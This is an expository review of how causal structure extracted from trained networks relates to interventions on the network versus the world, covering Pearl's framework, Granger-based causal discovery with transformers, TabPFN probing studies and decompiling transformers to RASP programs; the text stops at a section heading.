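# When causal structure extracted from trained models supports claims about interventions

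## Causal graphs, interventions, and what an extracted graph can describe

Training a neural network means adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Nobody can tell how the trained network works by reading its weights, so interpretability researchers try to find out by extracting smaller structures from it. These may be graphs of which quantities influence which, circuits (subsets of components and connections that the researcher believes produce a given behaviour), or sometimes whole programs. Researchers often use such a structure to predict what would happen if something changed. For example, a climate scientist may want to know whether warming one stretch of ocean would change rainfall elsewhere, and a safety engineer may want to know which part of a language model to edit so that it stops giving out dangerous instructions.

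Both claims are causal, but the scientist's is about the world and the engineer's is about the network. We need the standard mathematics of cause and effect, much of it developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to tell which claim an extracted graph supports.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and some noise by a stated function. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it by four parts: background variables whose values come from outside the model, the variables that the model explains, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable its function uses. Most of the graph's content is in its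 missing arrows because, as Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics*, an arrow from X to Y only allows for an influence, while a missing arrow rules one out.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside. Formally, it replaces the function that normally computes X with the constant x and leaves all the other functions unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which someone rolls two dice and announces only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is certainly zero. If the announcer instead reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is zero with probability 1/6, the same as without the intervention, because the reported sum no longer depends on the dice.

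Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels:

- **Seeing.** If a customer buys toothpaste, how likely is it that the customer also buys floss? Sales records answer this.
- **Doing.** What happens to sales if we double the price? Sales records alone don't answer this, because past price rises happened for reasons, and those reasons may have affected sales too.
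- **Counterfactual.** I took an aspirin and my headache went away. Would it have gone anyway? Even a perfect clinical trial leaves this open, since nobody can rerun my afternoon without the aspirin.

A model that lets us answer counterfactual questions also lets us answer questions about interventions. A model that lets us answer questions about interventions also lets us answer questions about observations, but neither implication holds in reverse.

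### The coin example

Let Z be a fair coin. X is 1 with probability 0.8 when Z = 1, and with probability 0.2 when Z = 0. Y is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.6Z. (If a story helps: Z is good general health, X is taking exercise, and Y is being well a year later.)

Start with seeing. X = 1 happens half the time overall, and X = 1 together with Z = 1 happens 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the time. So among the cases with X = 1, the share with Z = 1 is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. By the same reasoning the share is 0.2 among the cases with X = 0. Then:

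P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.78

P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22

The observed gap is 0.56. Now intervene. Under do(X = 1) the function that tied X to Z is gone, so X no longer tells us anything about the coin, and Z = 1 has its original probability of 0.5:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.40

The causal effect is 0.20. The other 0.36 of the observed gap comes from Z, which raises both X and Y. Pearl's general formula for this graph is P(Y | do(X=x)) = Σ P(Y | X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z), summed over the values z. The formula for the observational probability P(Y | X=x) is the same except that it weights by P(Z=z | X=x) instead of P(Z=z).

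In this example, the observed association exaggerates a real effect. An association can also have the opposite sign from the effect. Bareinboim and colleagues build a model of a drug that doctors mostly give to patients with a certain symptom, which only patients with a natural resistance to the disease show. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would. The drug lowers survival overall, but it looks beneficial because most of the people who get it would have lived anyway.

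Counterfactual questions need more than the probabilities given so far. For a case in the coin example where X = 1 and Y = 1, we can ask whether Y would still have been 1 had X been 0. If Y is determined by comparing one random number between 0 and 1 with 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.6Z, the answer is yes with probability 0.58 / 0.78, or about 0.74. If the mechanism instead uses one random number when X = 0 and a separate, independent one when X = 1, that probability is 0.51 / 0.78, or about 0.65. Both mechanisms give the same probabilities for all observations and for the results of every experiment.

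### Identifiability and dependency graphs

A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that fits the available evidence and assumptions. In the coin example, the counterfactual probability is not identifiable even from experiments.

The effect of X on Y cannot be identified from observation alone either, even with a million rows of X, Y and Z. To get 0.20, one has to know that Z influences X. If X influences Z instead, with X a fair coin and Z equal to 1 with probability 0.8 or 0.2 depending on X, the same rows appear with the same frequencies. But setting X now changes Z as well, and the effect on Y is the full 0.56. If Y comes first, with Z depending on Y and X depending on both, suitable probabilities again give exactly the same frequencies, but setting X has no effect on Y. Pearl notes that when a graph has an edge between every pair of variables, as all three of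 these do, its assumptions have no testable consequences in observational data. The direction of the arrows has to be learned from something else, such as an experiment or the order of events in time. More generally, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never settle questions at a higher one.

Frequencies give a dependency graph, in which an edge between two variables means that each carries information about the other, given the rest. *Covariate-dependent Graphical Model Estimation via Neural Networks with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) defines the graph so that two variables with no edge between them are independent given all the others. A natural way to build such a graph is to predict each variable from all the others, with one regression per variable. *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective* (2026) analyses "dependency networks",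 which use this strategy. A model that predicts each variable well from the others therefore already provides most of what is needed to build a dependency graph.

A dependency graph like this is not a causal graph. The three versions of the coin example share one dependency graph, a plain triangle. Some edges in a dependency graph also correspond to no causal arrow in either direction. In an example from Pearl, two coins are tossed separately and a witness reports whether at least one landed tails. If the report is "yes", learning that one coin is heads makes it certain that the other is tails. The dependency graph therefore joins the two coins, though neither affects the other. *Tensor Network Moral Graph Recovery of Discrete Probability Distributions* (2026) proves the general rule that, under standard assumptions, the edges join each cause to its direct effects and also join any two direct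 causes of the same effect.

### A trained network is a causal model too

A trained network fits the definition of a structural causal model very well. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) maps a language model onto this definition. The input text supplies the background variables, the internal activations and outputs are the explained variables, and the functions are the network's layers. To intervene, one overwrites an activation and runs the rest of the computation from there.

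A researcher can run this causal model on any input, stop it after any layer, edit a value and start it again. Every variable can be observed, and an ordinary feedforward network has no randomness. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure and manipulate the small parts exactly. The paper's test for an arrow from A to B can be carried out on a network. The researcher holds everything else at some setting, changes A, and checks whether the output of B's function changes. Counterfactuals also become easy in one respect, because the researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot go back and withhold a drug that a patient has already taken.

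In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the three levels to a model that refuses harmful requests. Finding that activations at some layer predict refusal is seeing, and it shows only that refusal can be decoded at that layer. Replacing those activations and watching the refusal rate change is doing. Asking which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its defences is a counterfactual question.

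Intervening on one part of a network leaves the other parts' functions unchanged, but it can change their values a great deal, sometimes in surprising ways. McGrath and colleagues disabled single attention layers (the parts that move information between positions in the text) in a language model with 7 billion parameters, and found that a later attention layer often partly compensated. The later layer still computed the same function, but on different inputs.

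Geiger and colleagues argue that in a sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but there are so many billions of them that they are useless to a human reader. The aim is to extract a smaller graph over variables a person can understand.

### Two graphs, two do-questions

The variables in a graph of the data's causes are quantities in the world that produced the training data. The variables in a graph of the network's computation are the trained network's inputs, internal states and outputs. Both graphs support statements containing do(), but these are about interventions on the world for the first graph and on the network for the second. McGrath and colleagues note that treating a network as a causal model does not amount to claiming that networks learn causal models of their training data. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) states that the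 causal structure studied in a model is the model's own and has a priori nothing to do with causal structure in the world.

With enough data from the coin example, a forecaster of Y trained on X will output 0.78 when its input is 1 and 0.22 when its input is 0. Changing the input from 0 to 1 therefore raises the forecast by 0.56. This is a real causal effect on the forecast, and repeated runs will confirm it, but the effect of X on Y is 0.20. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate symbols for the true feature of an object and the number given to the algorithm as input. The two are normally equal, but an intervention sets the input independently of the true feature and can affect only the algorithm's output.

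Would a better forecaster help? Train one on both X and Z and it will learn 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.6Z. Changing its X input now moves the forecast by 0.20, which is the right answer. But the three versions of the example produce identical data, so they also produce identical forecasters:

| How the data arise | Effect of X on Y in the world | Response of the forecaster with input X | Response of the forecaster with inputs X and Z |
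|---|---|---|---|
| Z causes X, and both cause Y | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| X causes Z, and both cause Y | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Y causes Z, and both cause X | 0 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

You need outside knowledge to determine which row you are in, for instance that Z happened before X and X before Y, because you can't work it out from the forecaster's internals alone. When conditions of that kind hold, an inference from the network to the world can be sound. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) gives some conditions under which a model's response to a changed input matches a direct causal effect.

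Without them, we can both mistake effects for causes and overlook real causes. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard decision-tree predictor to data from five small causal models and measured how much it relied on each feature. It relied heavily on a feature that was an effect of Y, so changing that feature would not change Y, just as changing a thermometer reading would not change a fever. It made little use of a feature that did cause Y, because another feature further along the same causal chain already carried the information.

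A network's computation can also differ from the dependency graph of its data. Janzing and colleagues consider a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, with data in which the two inputs are always equal. A popular method of dividing credit among inputs, when computed from observed dependence, gives half the credit to the ignored input. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) give exact definitions of three kinds of irrelevance. A feature is irrelevant to the network's function if the function can be written without it. It is statistically irrelevant if it is independent of Y given the other features, and causally irrelevant if setting it to different values does not change the distribution of Y. They prove that these definitions agree under some conditions and give counterexamples where they differ.

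### Two meanings of "faithful"

The word "faithful" causes trouble here because two neighbouring fields use it for different things.

In interpretability, "faithful" describes an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. It notes that the field has no agreed formal definition and argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still assess faithfulness through various proxies, each with its own assumptions, and the conclusions can differ from task to task. It is therefore safest to specify how a summary is faithful, because an extracted structure may match a network's outputs but not its responses to interventions.

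In causal discovery, the field that infers causal graphs from data, faithfulness is the assumption about the world that every independence in the data follows from the graph and none from exact cancellation. This assumption fails in the coin example if the rule for Y becomes 0.38 − 0.36X + 0.6Z. X then lowers the chance that Y = 1 by 0.36, but the coin's influence makes X appear to raise it by exactly 0.36, so Y = 1 half the time whether X is 0 or 1. Anyone who assumed faithfulness would conclude from that independence that X has no effect on Y.

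A graph can be faithful in the interpretability sense to a network whose data violate the faithfulness assumption, and it can be unfaithful to a network whose data satisfy that assumption. A theorem in *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) involves both ideas. It shows that the extracted graph matches the dependence structure of a simplified stand-in for the forecaster, which the paper calls faithfulness. The theorem connects the graph to the causes in the data only if the graph is also faithful to the true causal graph.

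### Four positions and three questions

Researchers disagree about which of the two graphs to look for and what counts as finding it. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, argue that under stated assumptions a network that forecasts well has identified the direct causes in its data, so researchers can extract the data's causal graph from the network. Researchers who decompile networks look for the network's own algorithm and try to rewrite its weights and activations as a program or circuit that a person can follow. Geiger and colleagues, with others who work on causal abstraction, start from a proposed algorithm and accept it to the extent that interventions on the network have the results the algorithm predicts. They most often use interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with one from a run on another input. Joshi and colleagues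 hold that each claim should go no further than the answer its evidence identifies.

The papers differ on three questions. The first is whether a trained model can be used to predict what would happen if we acted on the world, or only what the model itself would do. The second is how freely parts of a network can be matched to the variables of a causal model before almost any causal model can be made to fit. The third is whether it matters if several different structures fit the same network equally well.

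## The case that a good predictor reveals the causes in its data

Suppose a network forecasts every variable in a system from the recent past of all of them, as accurately as the data allow. Under certain conditions, each forecast depends on exactly the direct causes of the variable it predicts. A climate scientist could then extract a causal graph from such a network, even for a system too large for ordinary causal-discovery methods. Wang and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach, with a theorem, an extraction method and a long series of simulations.

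### Granger causality

The economist Clive Granger proposed the basic idea in 1969. X Granger-causes Y if past values of X improve predictions of Y made from Y's own past. To test this, a researcher fits one regression that predicts Y from its own past and another that also uses the past of X, then checks whether adding X reliably reduces the errors. When there are more than two series, both regressions also include the past of the others.

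Despite its name, the Granger causality test only measures whether knowing one quantity improves predictions of another, as *BrainDyn* (2026) points out. In 2010, Halbert White and Xun Lu proved that if hidden influences meet a certain condition, Granger causality and direct causation coincide, except in edge cases where a real cause leaves no trace in the data. Wang and colleagues add an assumption that rules out these cases, and they replace the test's comparison of regressions with a gradient, which is easy to compute in a neural network. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) had already examined whether a network that learns to forecast many series together also learns their Granger structure.

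### The gradient-energy theorem

Wang and colleagues assume that the world produces variable i at time t by the rule

X_{i,t} = f_i(Pa(i,t), U_t, N_{i,t})

Pa(i,t) are the parents, meaning the past values that directly cause X_{i,t}. U_t stands for hidden influences, and N_{i,t} is noise that is independent of everything earlier. The forecaster receives the last L time steps of every variable. There are four main assumptions:

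- Conditional exogeneity: given the parents, the hidden influences are independent of all the other inputs.
- No instantaneous effects: every cause acts at least one time step before its effect.
- Window coverage: the L time steps are enough to include every parent.
- Faithfulness: every independence in the data follows from the graph and none from exact cancellation.

The theorem is that variable j, ℓ steps back, is a parent of X_{i,t} exactly when

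H = E[ (∂ log p(X_{i,t} | past) / ∂x_{j,t−ℓ})² ] > 0

Here p(X_{i,t} | past) is the probability density of the next value given everything in the window. The derivative measures how much the logarithm of that density shifts when one past value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Squaring stops positive and negative shifts from cancelling, and E averages over the data. Wang and colleagues call H the score gradient energy.

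For example, let Y_t = 0.8 A_{t−1} + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Then H for A is 0.8² = 0.64, and H for any variable outside the equation is zero. For Gaussian noise with any constant variance σ², H is the average squared gradient of the best forecast, divided by σ².

H also detects causes that leave the average unchanged. Let Y_t = e^{0.5C} × noise, where C is a value from the previous step. The best forecast of Y_t is zero whatever C is, so its gradient with respect to C is zero. But C changes how widely Y_t varies, and H is 0.5. An ordinary Granger test on the mean would miss this cause.

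If an input is not a parent, it doesn't appear in the equation, and by conditional exogeneity it is independent of the hidden influences given the parents. The density of the next value therefore doesn't depend on it, and H is zero. If H were also zero for a parent, the next value would be independent of that parent given all the other inputs. The graph implies no such independence, so faithfulness rules this out.

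The theorem concerns the distribution of the data, so the argument applies to any model that learns that distribution well enough, not only to transformers. Wang and colleagues note this and get comparable results in many settings from a convolutional network, an older and simpler design.

### Where the causal information comes from

H is zero exactly when the next value is independent of an input given the other inputs. H alone therefore gives only a dependency graph between the past and the present, which becomes a causal graph under the assumptions.

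Time order determines the direction of the causal arrows. In the coin example, three different causal models produced identical data. If we know that Z came first, then X, then Y, the only model that fits is the one in which Z causes X and both cause Y. The response of a forecaster that uses both inputs (0.20) is then the true effect. The argument therefore suits time series better than tables, which don't record the order of events.

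Conditional exogeneity concerns hidden common causes. Suppose an unrecorded weather front moves a barometer now and brings rain an hour later. Let the front's strength U have variance 1, and let the barometer reading and the rainfall each equal U plus independent noise of variance 1. The best forecast of rainfall is half the barometer reading, and H is 0.25 / 1.5, or about 0.17. The theorem's criterion would put an arrow from barometer to rain, even though moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. A better forecaster wouldn't help, because this forecast is already the best available.

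The theorem still applies when there are some hidden common causes. Suppose nobody records Z in the coin example, so the forecaster of Y has only X. X is a real parent of Y, and there are no other inputs for Z to be entangled with, so conditional exogeneity holds. (The theorem covers continuous variables, but the same reasoning works for coins.) The extracted graph correctly has an arrow from X to Y, but the forecaster's response to X is 0.56, while the effect of X on Y is 0.20. So even when all four assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only which arrows exist, not how large the effects are.

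Wang and colleagues defend faithfulness by arguing that exact cancellations almost never occur. H also reduces the problem because it holds the other inputs fixed. In the earlier example, X lowered the chance that Y = 1 by 0.36 and Z masked this. A forecaster given both inputs would respond to X by exactly −0.36, so the arrow would appear unless Z were hidden.

The assumption of no instantaneous effects looks harder to satisfy, since it depends on the sampling rate. In daily data, any cause that acts within hours counts as instantaneous. If C affects A overnight and A affects B the same morning, a forecaster that has only yesterday's values will show an arrow from C to B and none from A to B.

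### From a trained network to a graph

Wang and colleagues extract a graph in four steps:

1. Train a transformer to predict the next values of all the variables from the window. The training objective is squared error, with no term that rewards causal structure.
2. For each forecast, compute a relevance score for every input. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and, in the version used here, multiplies each input by an adjusted gradient.
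3. Average the absolute scores over many samples.
4. For each target variable, keep the k inputs with the highest averages and call them its parents.

This procedure departs from the theorem in several ways. A network trained on squared error learns only the average of the next value, so it would assign no relevance to a cause like C above, which changes only the spread. *Mask2Cause* (2026) presents a method that aims to find such causes. The procedure also uses the relevance score in place of the squared gradient. Finally, in the theorem any H > 0 is enough for an edge, but a trained network has a small nonzero gradient for almost every input, so someone has to choose a cutoff.

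Wang and colleagues find that on linear data, setting k far from the true number of parents can change the results significantly. The main simulations use k = 3, which is also the average number of parents the simulator gives each variable. They also tried a rule that doesn't require knowing the number of parents, which keeps every input whose share of the total relevance is above average. This rule did about as well on small problems but lost precision as the window grew.

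Wang and colleagues found that attention, the weights with which a transformer combines information from different positions, gave fairly accurate graphs in a one-layer transformer, close to those from relevance scores. In deeper transformers, attention revealed little of the structure. After a few layers, each position holds a mixture of information from many inputs, so a large weight on a position no longer means a large influence from the variable that started there. A causal reading of attention in a deep network therefore needs its own justification. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues derive one for GPT models in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, and attach a confidence score to the structures they extract.

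### The simulations

Wang and colleagues score the graphs in their simulations by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported edges that are real) and recall (the share of real edges that the method reports). A perfect graph scores 1. The table gives some of their results, with four standard methods for comparison. DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM fit linear models of the whole system, and PCMCI runs many conditional independence tests, which are linear here.

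| Simulated data | Transformer | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM | PCMCI | Multivariate Granger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 variables | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Linear, lags up to 50 steps | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Neural-network mechanisms, non-additive noise | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
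| Linear, graph changes once, 1 million samples | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.15 | no result |
| Linear, ten successive graphs, 1 million samples | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.12 | no result |

Although the transformer has no causal objective, it does about as well as the best specialised methods on simple linear data. It does better than they do on large nonlinear systems and on systems whose causes change over time. More data also helps it. When the graph changes once, its F1 rises from 0.62 at 50,000 samples to 0.79 at a million, while DYNOTEARS stays near 0.45.

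The comparison somewhat overstates the transformer's advantage. The linear methods were bound to struggle on nonlinear data, though two nonlinear methods also did badly, scoring 0.18 and 0.02 at 100 variables. More importantly, Wang and colleagues gave the transformer's graph the right average number of parents but ran the other methods with default settings. On linear data with 100 variables, PCMCI found every real edge, but only a tenth of the edges it reported were real. Keeping only its three strongest edges per variable might have closed much of the gap. The results for long lags in nonlinear systems are hard to use because most of the baseline scores are identical to those for linear systems.

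Wang and colleagues also ran tests on CausalTime, a benchmark of realistic air-quality, traffic and medical data with reference graphs. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A one-layer transformer with a penalty to keep its gradients sparse scored 0.87, 0.70 and 0.72 on the three datasets. A plain two-layer network scored 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87, and the best existing methods scored 0.93, 0.73 and 0.82. The plain network's success fits the theorem better than it fits the paper's title, because the theorem doesn't require a transformer.

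Wang and colleagues tested whether a large pretrained forecaster can supply causal graphs for data it was not trained on, as it might if prediction alone teaches causal structure. They used Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, on three linear datasets. Its forecasts were good but the graphs fell short, and fine-tuning on each dataset improved both. They conclude that current models of this kind recover causal structure noisily and may not be practical yet.

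### Hidden variables and the repair

The transformer's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.86 when Wang and colleagues hid three variables, to 0.80 when they hid five and to 0.60 when they hid ten. DYNOTEARS's F1 stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. Wang and colleagues explain that transformers have no mechanism for hidden variables and so tend to learn spurious links.

These numbers are weak evidence of spurious links, although the theory does predict such links, as in the barometer example. Choosing three parents for each of ten variables always produces 30 edges. Hiding variables also removes their edges from the true graph, and the precision figures imply that the number of real edges fell from about 27 to about 13. The transformer found all the real edges, with recall of 1.00 throughout, so the rest of its 30 edges had to be false, and a perfect ranking of the inputs would have scored the same.

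Wang and colleagues repair the graph by passing it to L-PCMCI, a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. L-PCMCI searches only among the transformer's edges, which saves a lot of computation, and the combination is much more accurate than the transformer alone. Some of the improvement may come from dropping the quota of three. They handle instantaneous effects similarly, adding every possible same-time edge and refining the result with another algorithm, such as PCMCI+.

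This seems a sensible way to work, but the forecaster supplies only a shortlist of edges. Further independence tests on the data determine which edges are causal, under that algorithm's assumptions.

### What the intervention check confirms

Wang and colleagues also check the relevance scores by intervening on the network's inputs. They change each input by one standard deviation and measure the average change in the network's forecasts. These changes are highly correlated with the relevance scores, and the correlation is stronger on linear data, where the network has learned the structure better.

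These are interventions on the forecaster's inputs. In the barometer example, one standard deviation is about 1.41, so raising the barometer input by that much raises the rainfall forecast by about 0.71. The relevance score would also be high, and the check would pass, but moving the real needle would not change the rain. The check is good evidence that relevance scores capture what the forecaster uses. The evidence about the world comes from the F1 scores, which measure how closely the extracted graph matches the one that generated the data.

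The simulator would have allowed a stronger test. One could set a variable to a chosen value, let the simulation run, and check whether the forecaster predicts what follows.

### Does forecasting well mean having the right graph?

The theorem assumes that the model has learned the conditional distribution exactly. Real forecasters only approximate it, and a small forecasting error can hide a large error in the graph. For example, if a cause has a coefficient of 0.05 and both the input and the noise have variance 1, omitting that cause removes an edge from the graph but raises the mean squared error only from 1 to 1.0025. Few people would notice an increase of 0.25%.

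In *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026), the model with the lowest forecasting error on one simulated system recovered the graph poorly. On a network of springs with 100 nodes, the paper's own method even forecast slightly better with the graph it had learned (error 0.0056) than with the true graph (0.0073).

*Causal Local States* (2026) explains why forecasting well and finding causes can require different sets of variables. In theory, a variable's true parents are the best possible set of predictors. With limited data they may not be, and a link due to a hidden common cause can help a forecast even though it is not causal. Causal-discovery algorithms try to remove such links, whereas training for forecasting accuracy tends to keep them.

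*Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (2026) challenges the idea that a good predictor reveals the causes in its data. In Mamba, a sequence model that is not a transformer, multiplying two of the trained weight matrices initially appeared to recover Granger-causal graphs from synthetic data. In early experiments, the method also seemed to work across architectures, and to work even better with data from interventions. All of these findings proved less robust than they first appeared.

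In *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026) find that when the causal features are strongly correlated, a transformer's training converges to a predictor that uses almost nothing else, including spurious cues from effects. Their analysis covers a simplified transformer and a minimal causal chain. If the result extends further, training itself might sometimes partly substitute for the time order in Wang and colleagues' theorem. Nobody can count on this in general, because the decision trees that Flaxman and colleagues trained relied heavily on an effect of the target.

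### TabPFN: in the network or in the decoder?

A model of tabular data is a harder test because tables have no time order. Several groups have studied TabPFN, a transformer that reads a table of labelled rows and predicts the label of a new row in a single pass, without further training. Its developers trained it only to predict, but they used synthetic tables generated from structural causal models with a wide variety of causal structures.

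In *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025), researchers trained a decoder network to turn the activations of a frozen TabPFN into a causal graph. On 500 new datasets with 5 to 20 variables, the decoder's graphs were better than those of several classical algorithms. Their AUROC was close to that of AVICI, a network built specifically for causal discovery, but their average precision, a stricter measure when real edges are rare, fell as the number of variables grew. Activations from layers 4 to 6 of TabPFN's 12 worked best.

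The decoder may have computed the graph itself instead of extracting it from TabPFN. It has most of the 3.6 million adjustable parameters and was trained on about 3.2 million datasets, each with the correct graph supplied. Three quarters of these datasets, and all the test datasets, included samples labelled as coming from interventions. Much of the evidence about the direction of the arrows was therefore in the input, and AVICI shows that a network can learn to find graphs from such input without TabPFN.

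The controls help separate the effect of TabPFN's training from that of the decoder. Results were worse when the researchers gave TabPFN random weights, bypassed its main layers, or first retrained it to predict badly, so its training makes the graph easier to recover. But removing the decoder also made results much worse, and the paper reports that the decoder's design has a comparably strong effect. This suggests that TabPFN's activations are useful inputs for causal discovery. It is much weaker evidence that TabPFN contains a complete causal graph, or that its predictions depend on one.

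Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, give another reason to suspect that the decoder computes much of the graph itself. They gave TabPFN many separate tables that followed the rule z = αx + βy, with different coefficients in each, and trained a small network to recover α and β from the activations. The network failed on the separate tables but succeeded when they merged everything into one table, though they suspect that it was then identifying which group each row came from. If TabPFN encodes even two coefficients differently for every table, a decoder that recovers whole graphs across tables is probably doing much of the computation.

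Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, avoid this problem by measuring TabPFN's attention directly, without a trained decoder, so any pattern they find is in the network. They generated 300 linear causal models with 5 to 12 variables, and 300 nonlinear ones. For each, they ranked the inputs by the attention they received from the target's position and checked whether the target's parents ranked highest. On the linear models, with TabPFN in classification mode, the AUROC was 0.52 at the start of the network, 0.89 at layer 5 and 0.94 at layer 10. In regression mode it reached 0.98. By layer 8, parents received about three times as much attention as other variables, and indirect causes received no more than unrelated ones.

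The pattern may not be causal, however. Li and colleagues always put the target last in the causal order, so it had causes but no effects. A variable's Markov blanket, the set of inputs that carry information about it given all the others, normally includes its direct causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. Here it contains only the direct causes, so a network that had learned only which inputs are useful for prediction would get the same high scores. A test of whether the network learned causal direction would need a target with both causes and effects, to see whether the causes receive more attention. Between pairs of inputs, where direction does matter, the signal is much weaker. Single attention heads scored close to chance on average, and a classifier trained on all six heads scored between 0.60 and 0.68.

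Li and colleagues also tried steering TabPFN with a causal graph that a separate algorithm had learned. Without retraining the model, they increased the target's attention to its ancestors or to its Markov blanket. On simulated data whose distribution changed between training and test, steering raised AUROC by 0.011, or by 0.029 when they could tune its strength on a similar change. A random graph gave no gain. On two groups of hospital patients, steering gave no reliable improvement. The simulated gains, though small, suggest that TabPFN was not already fully using the causal structure.

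Other evidence suggests that TabPFN can predict well without much use of a graph. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) finds that its predictions largely follow a vote at layer 9 among the labels of the rows that receive the most attention. This vote has a correlation of 0.89 with the predicted probabilities. Making the attention uniform at that layer cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common label. Such models may gain little in training from learning more than this. *Use What You Know* (2026) reports that on synthetic tables like those used to train them, the right answers to causal and observational questions differ relatively little. In the same paper, models that received the true graph as an extra input estimated causal effects significantly better.

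A transformer can, in principle, carry out causal discovery inside its layers. In *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, Roy and Karmakar (2026) set a transformer's weights by hand so that it exactly reproduces each step of a standard discovery algorithm. It also reproduces the algorithm's mistakes, so a causal graph that a network really computes could still be wrong about the world. The ordinary attention models they trained did not learn to run the algorithm reliably, and whether training can find such weights remains an open question.

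## The case for decompiling a network into a program or circuit

Researchers who decompile a trained network want to describe what it computes in a form that a person can follow. In the coin example, they would recover the formula 0.22 + 0.56X, which the model uses to forecast Y from X, without claiming to have found the effect of X on Y.

The main argument for decompiling a network is that researchers can examine all of it, so experiments can expose a mistaken account of the computation. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, need assumptions about hidden influences because nobody can record everything that happens in a climate. With a correct account, researchers could also answer questions that test scores leave open, such as whether a network that sorts lists of 50 numbers will sort lists of 150.

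A human-readable account of a network has to leave out almost everything in the weights. The methods differ in what they leave out and in how they check that the omissions didn't matter.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

RASP is a small programming language whose basic operations mirror those of a transformer. Theorists use it to work out what transformers can compute. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead start from a trained transformer and recover a program from it.

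Their dialect of RASP has four main operations:

- **Select** scores every pair of positions in the input for how strongly one should attend to the other.
- **Aggregate** turns those scores into weights and takes a weighted average of some variable over the current and earlier positions.
- **Element-wise operations** apply a function at each position separately. They stand for the network's MLPs, the layers that process each position on its own.
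- **Project** turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens, which are the words or symbols that the network reads and writes.

The first step is to translate the transformer into a program. A transformer keeps a running total at each position, and every component adds its output to that total. The translation splits the total into the paths by which information arrived, such as "the current token" or "the tokens that a certain attention head attended to", and gives each path its own variable. Many weight matrices then become tables indexed by tokens or positions, which a person can read. Huang and colleagues prove that the program computes exactly the same outputs as the transformer, provided that layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, can be replaced by a linear operation without changing the network's behaviour.

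The full program becomes far too long to read as the network gains layers. For a network with one layer of four attention heads, it has 56 lines. Each further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and every head needs a line for each pair of variables, so with four layers the program has 16,201,616 lines.

The second step prunes parts of the program that have negligible causal effect. Huang and colleagues attach adjustable gates to parts of the program and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the program's outputs close to the network's. Each closed gate replaces the value passing through it with a constant. They trained the four-layer network to find the most frequent character in a string, and pruning cut its program from 16 million lines to three. The pruned program for the one-layer network trained on the same task also has three lines.

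Finally, they try to replace each remaining matrix or function with a named primitive from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position". They keep a replacement if the program still behaves enough like the network. Where no primitive fits, they simplify the matrix or inspect by hand what the function does.

Huang and colleagues score each program by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it makes the same predictions as the network at every position that counts towards the training objective. From the programs that score at least 90%, they choose the shortest.

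### A recovered program

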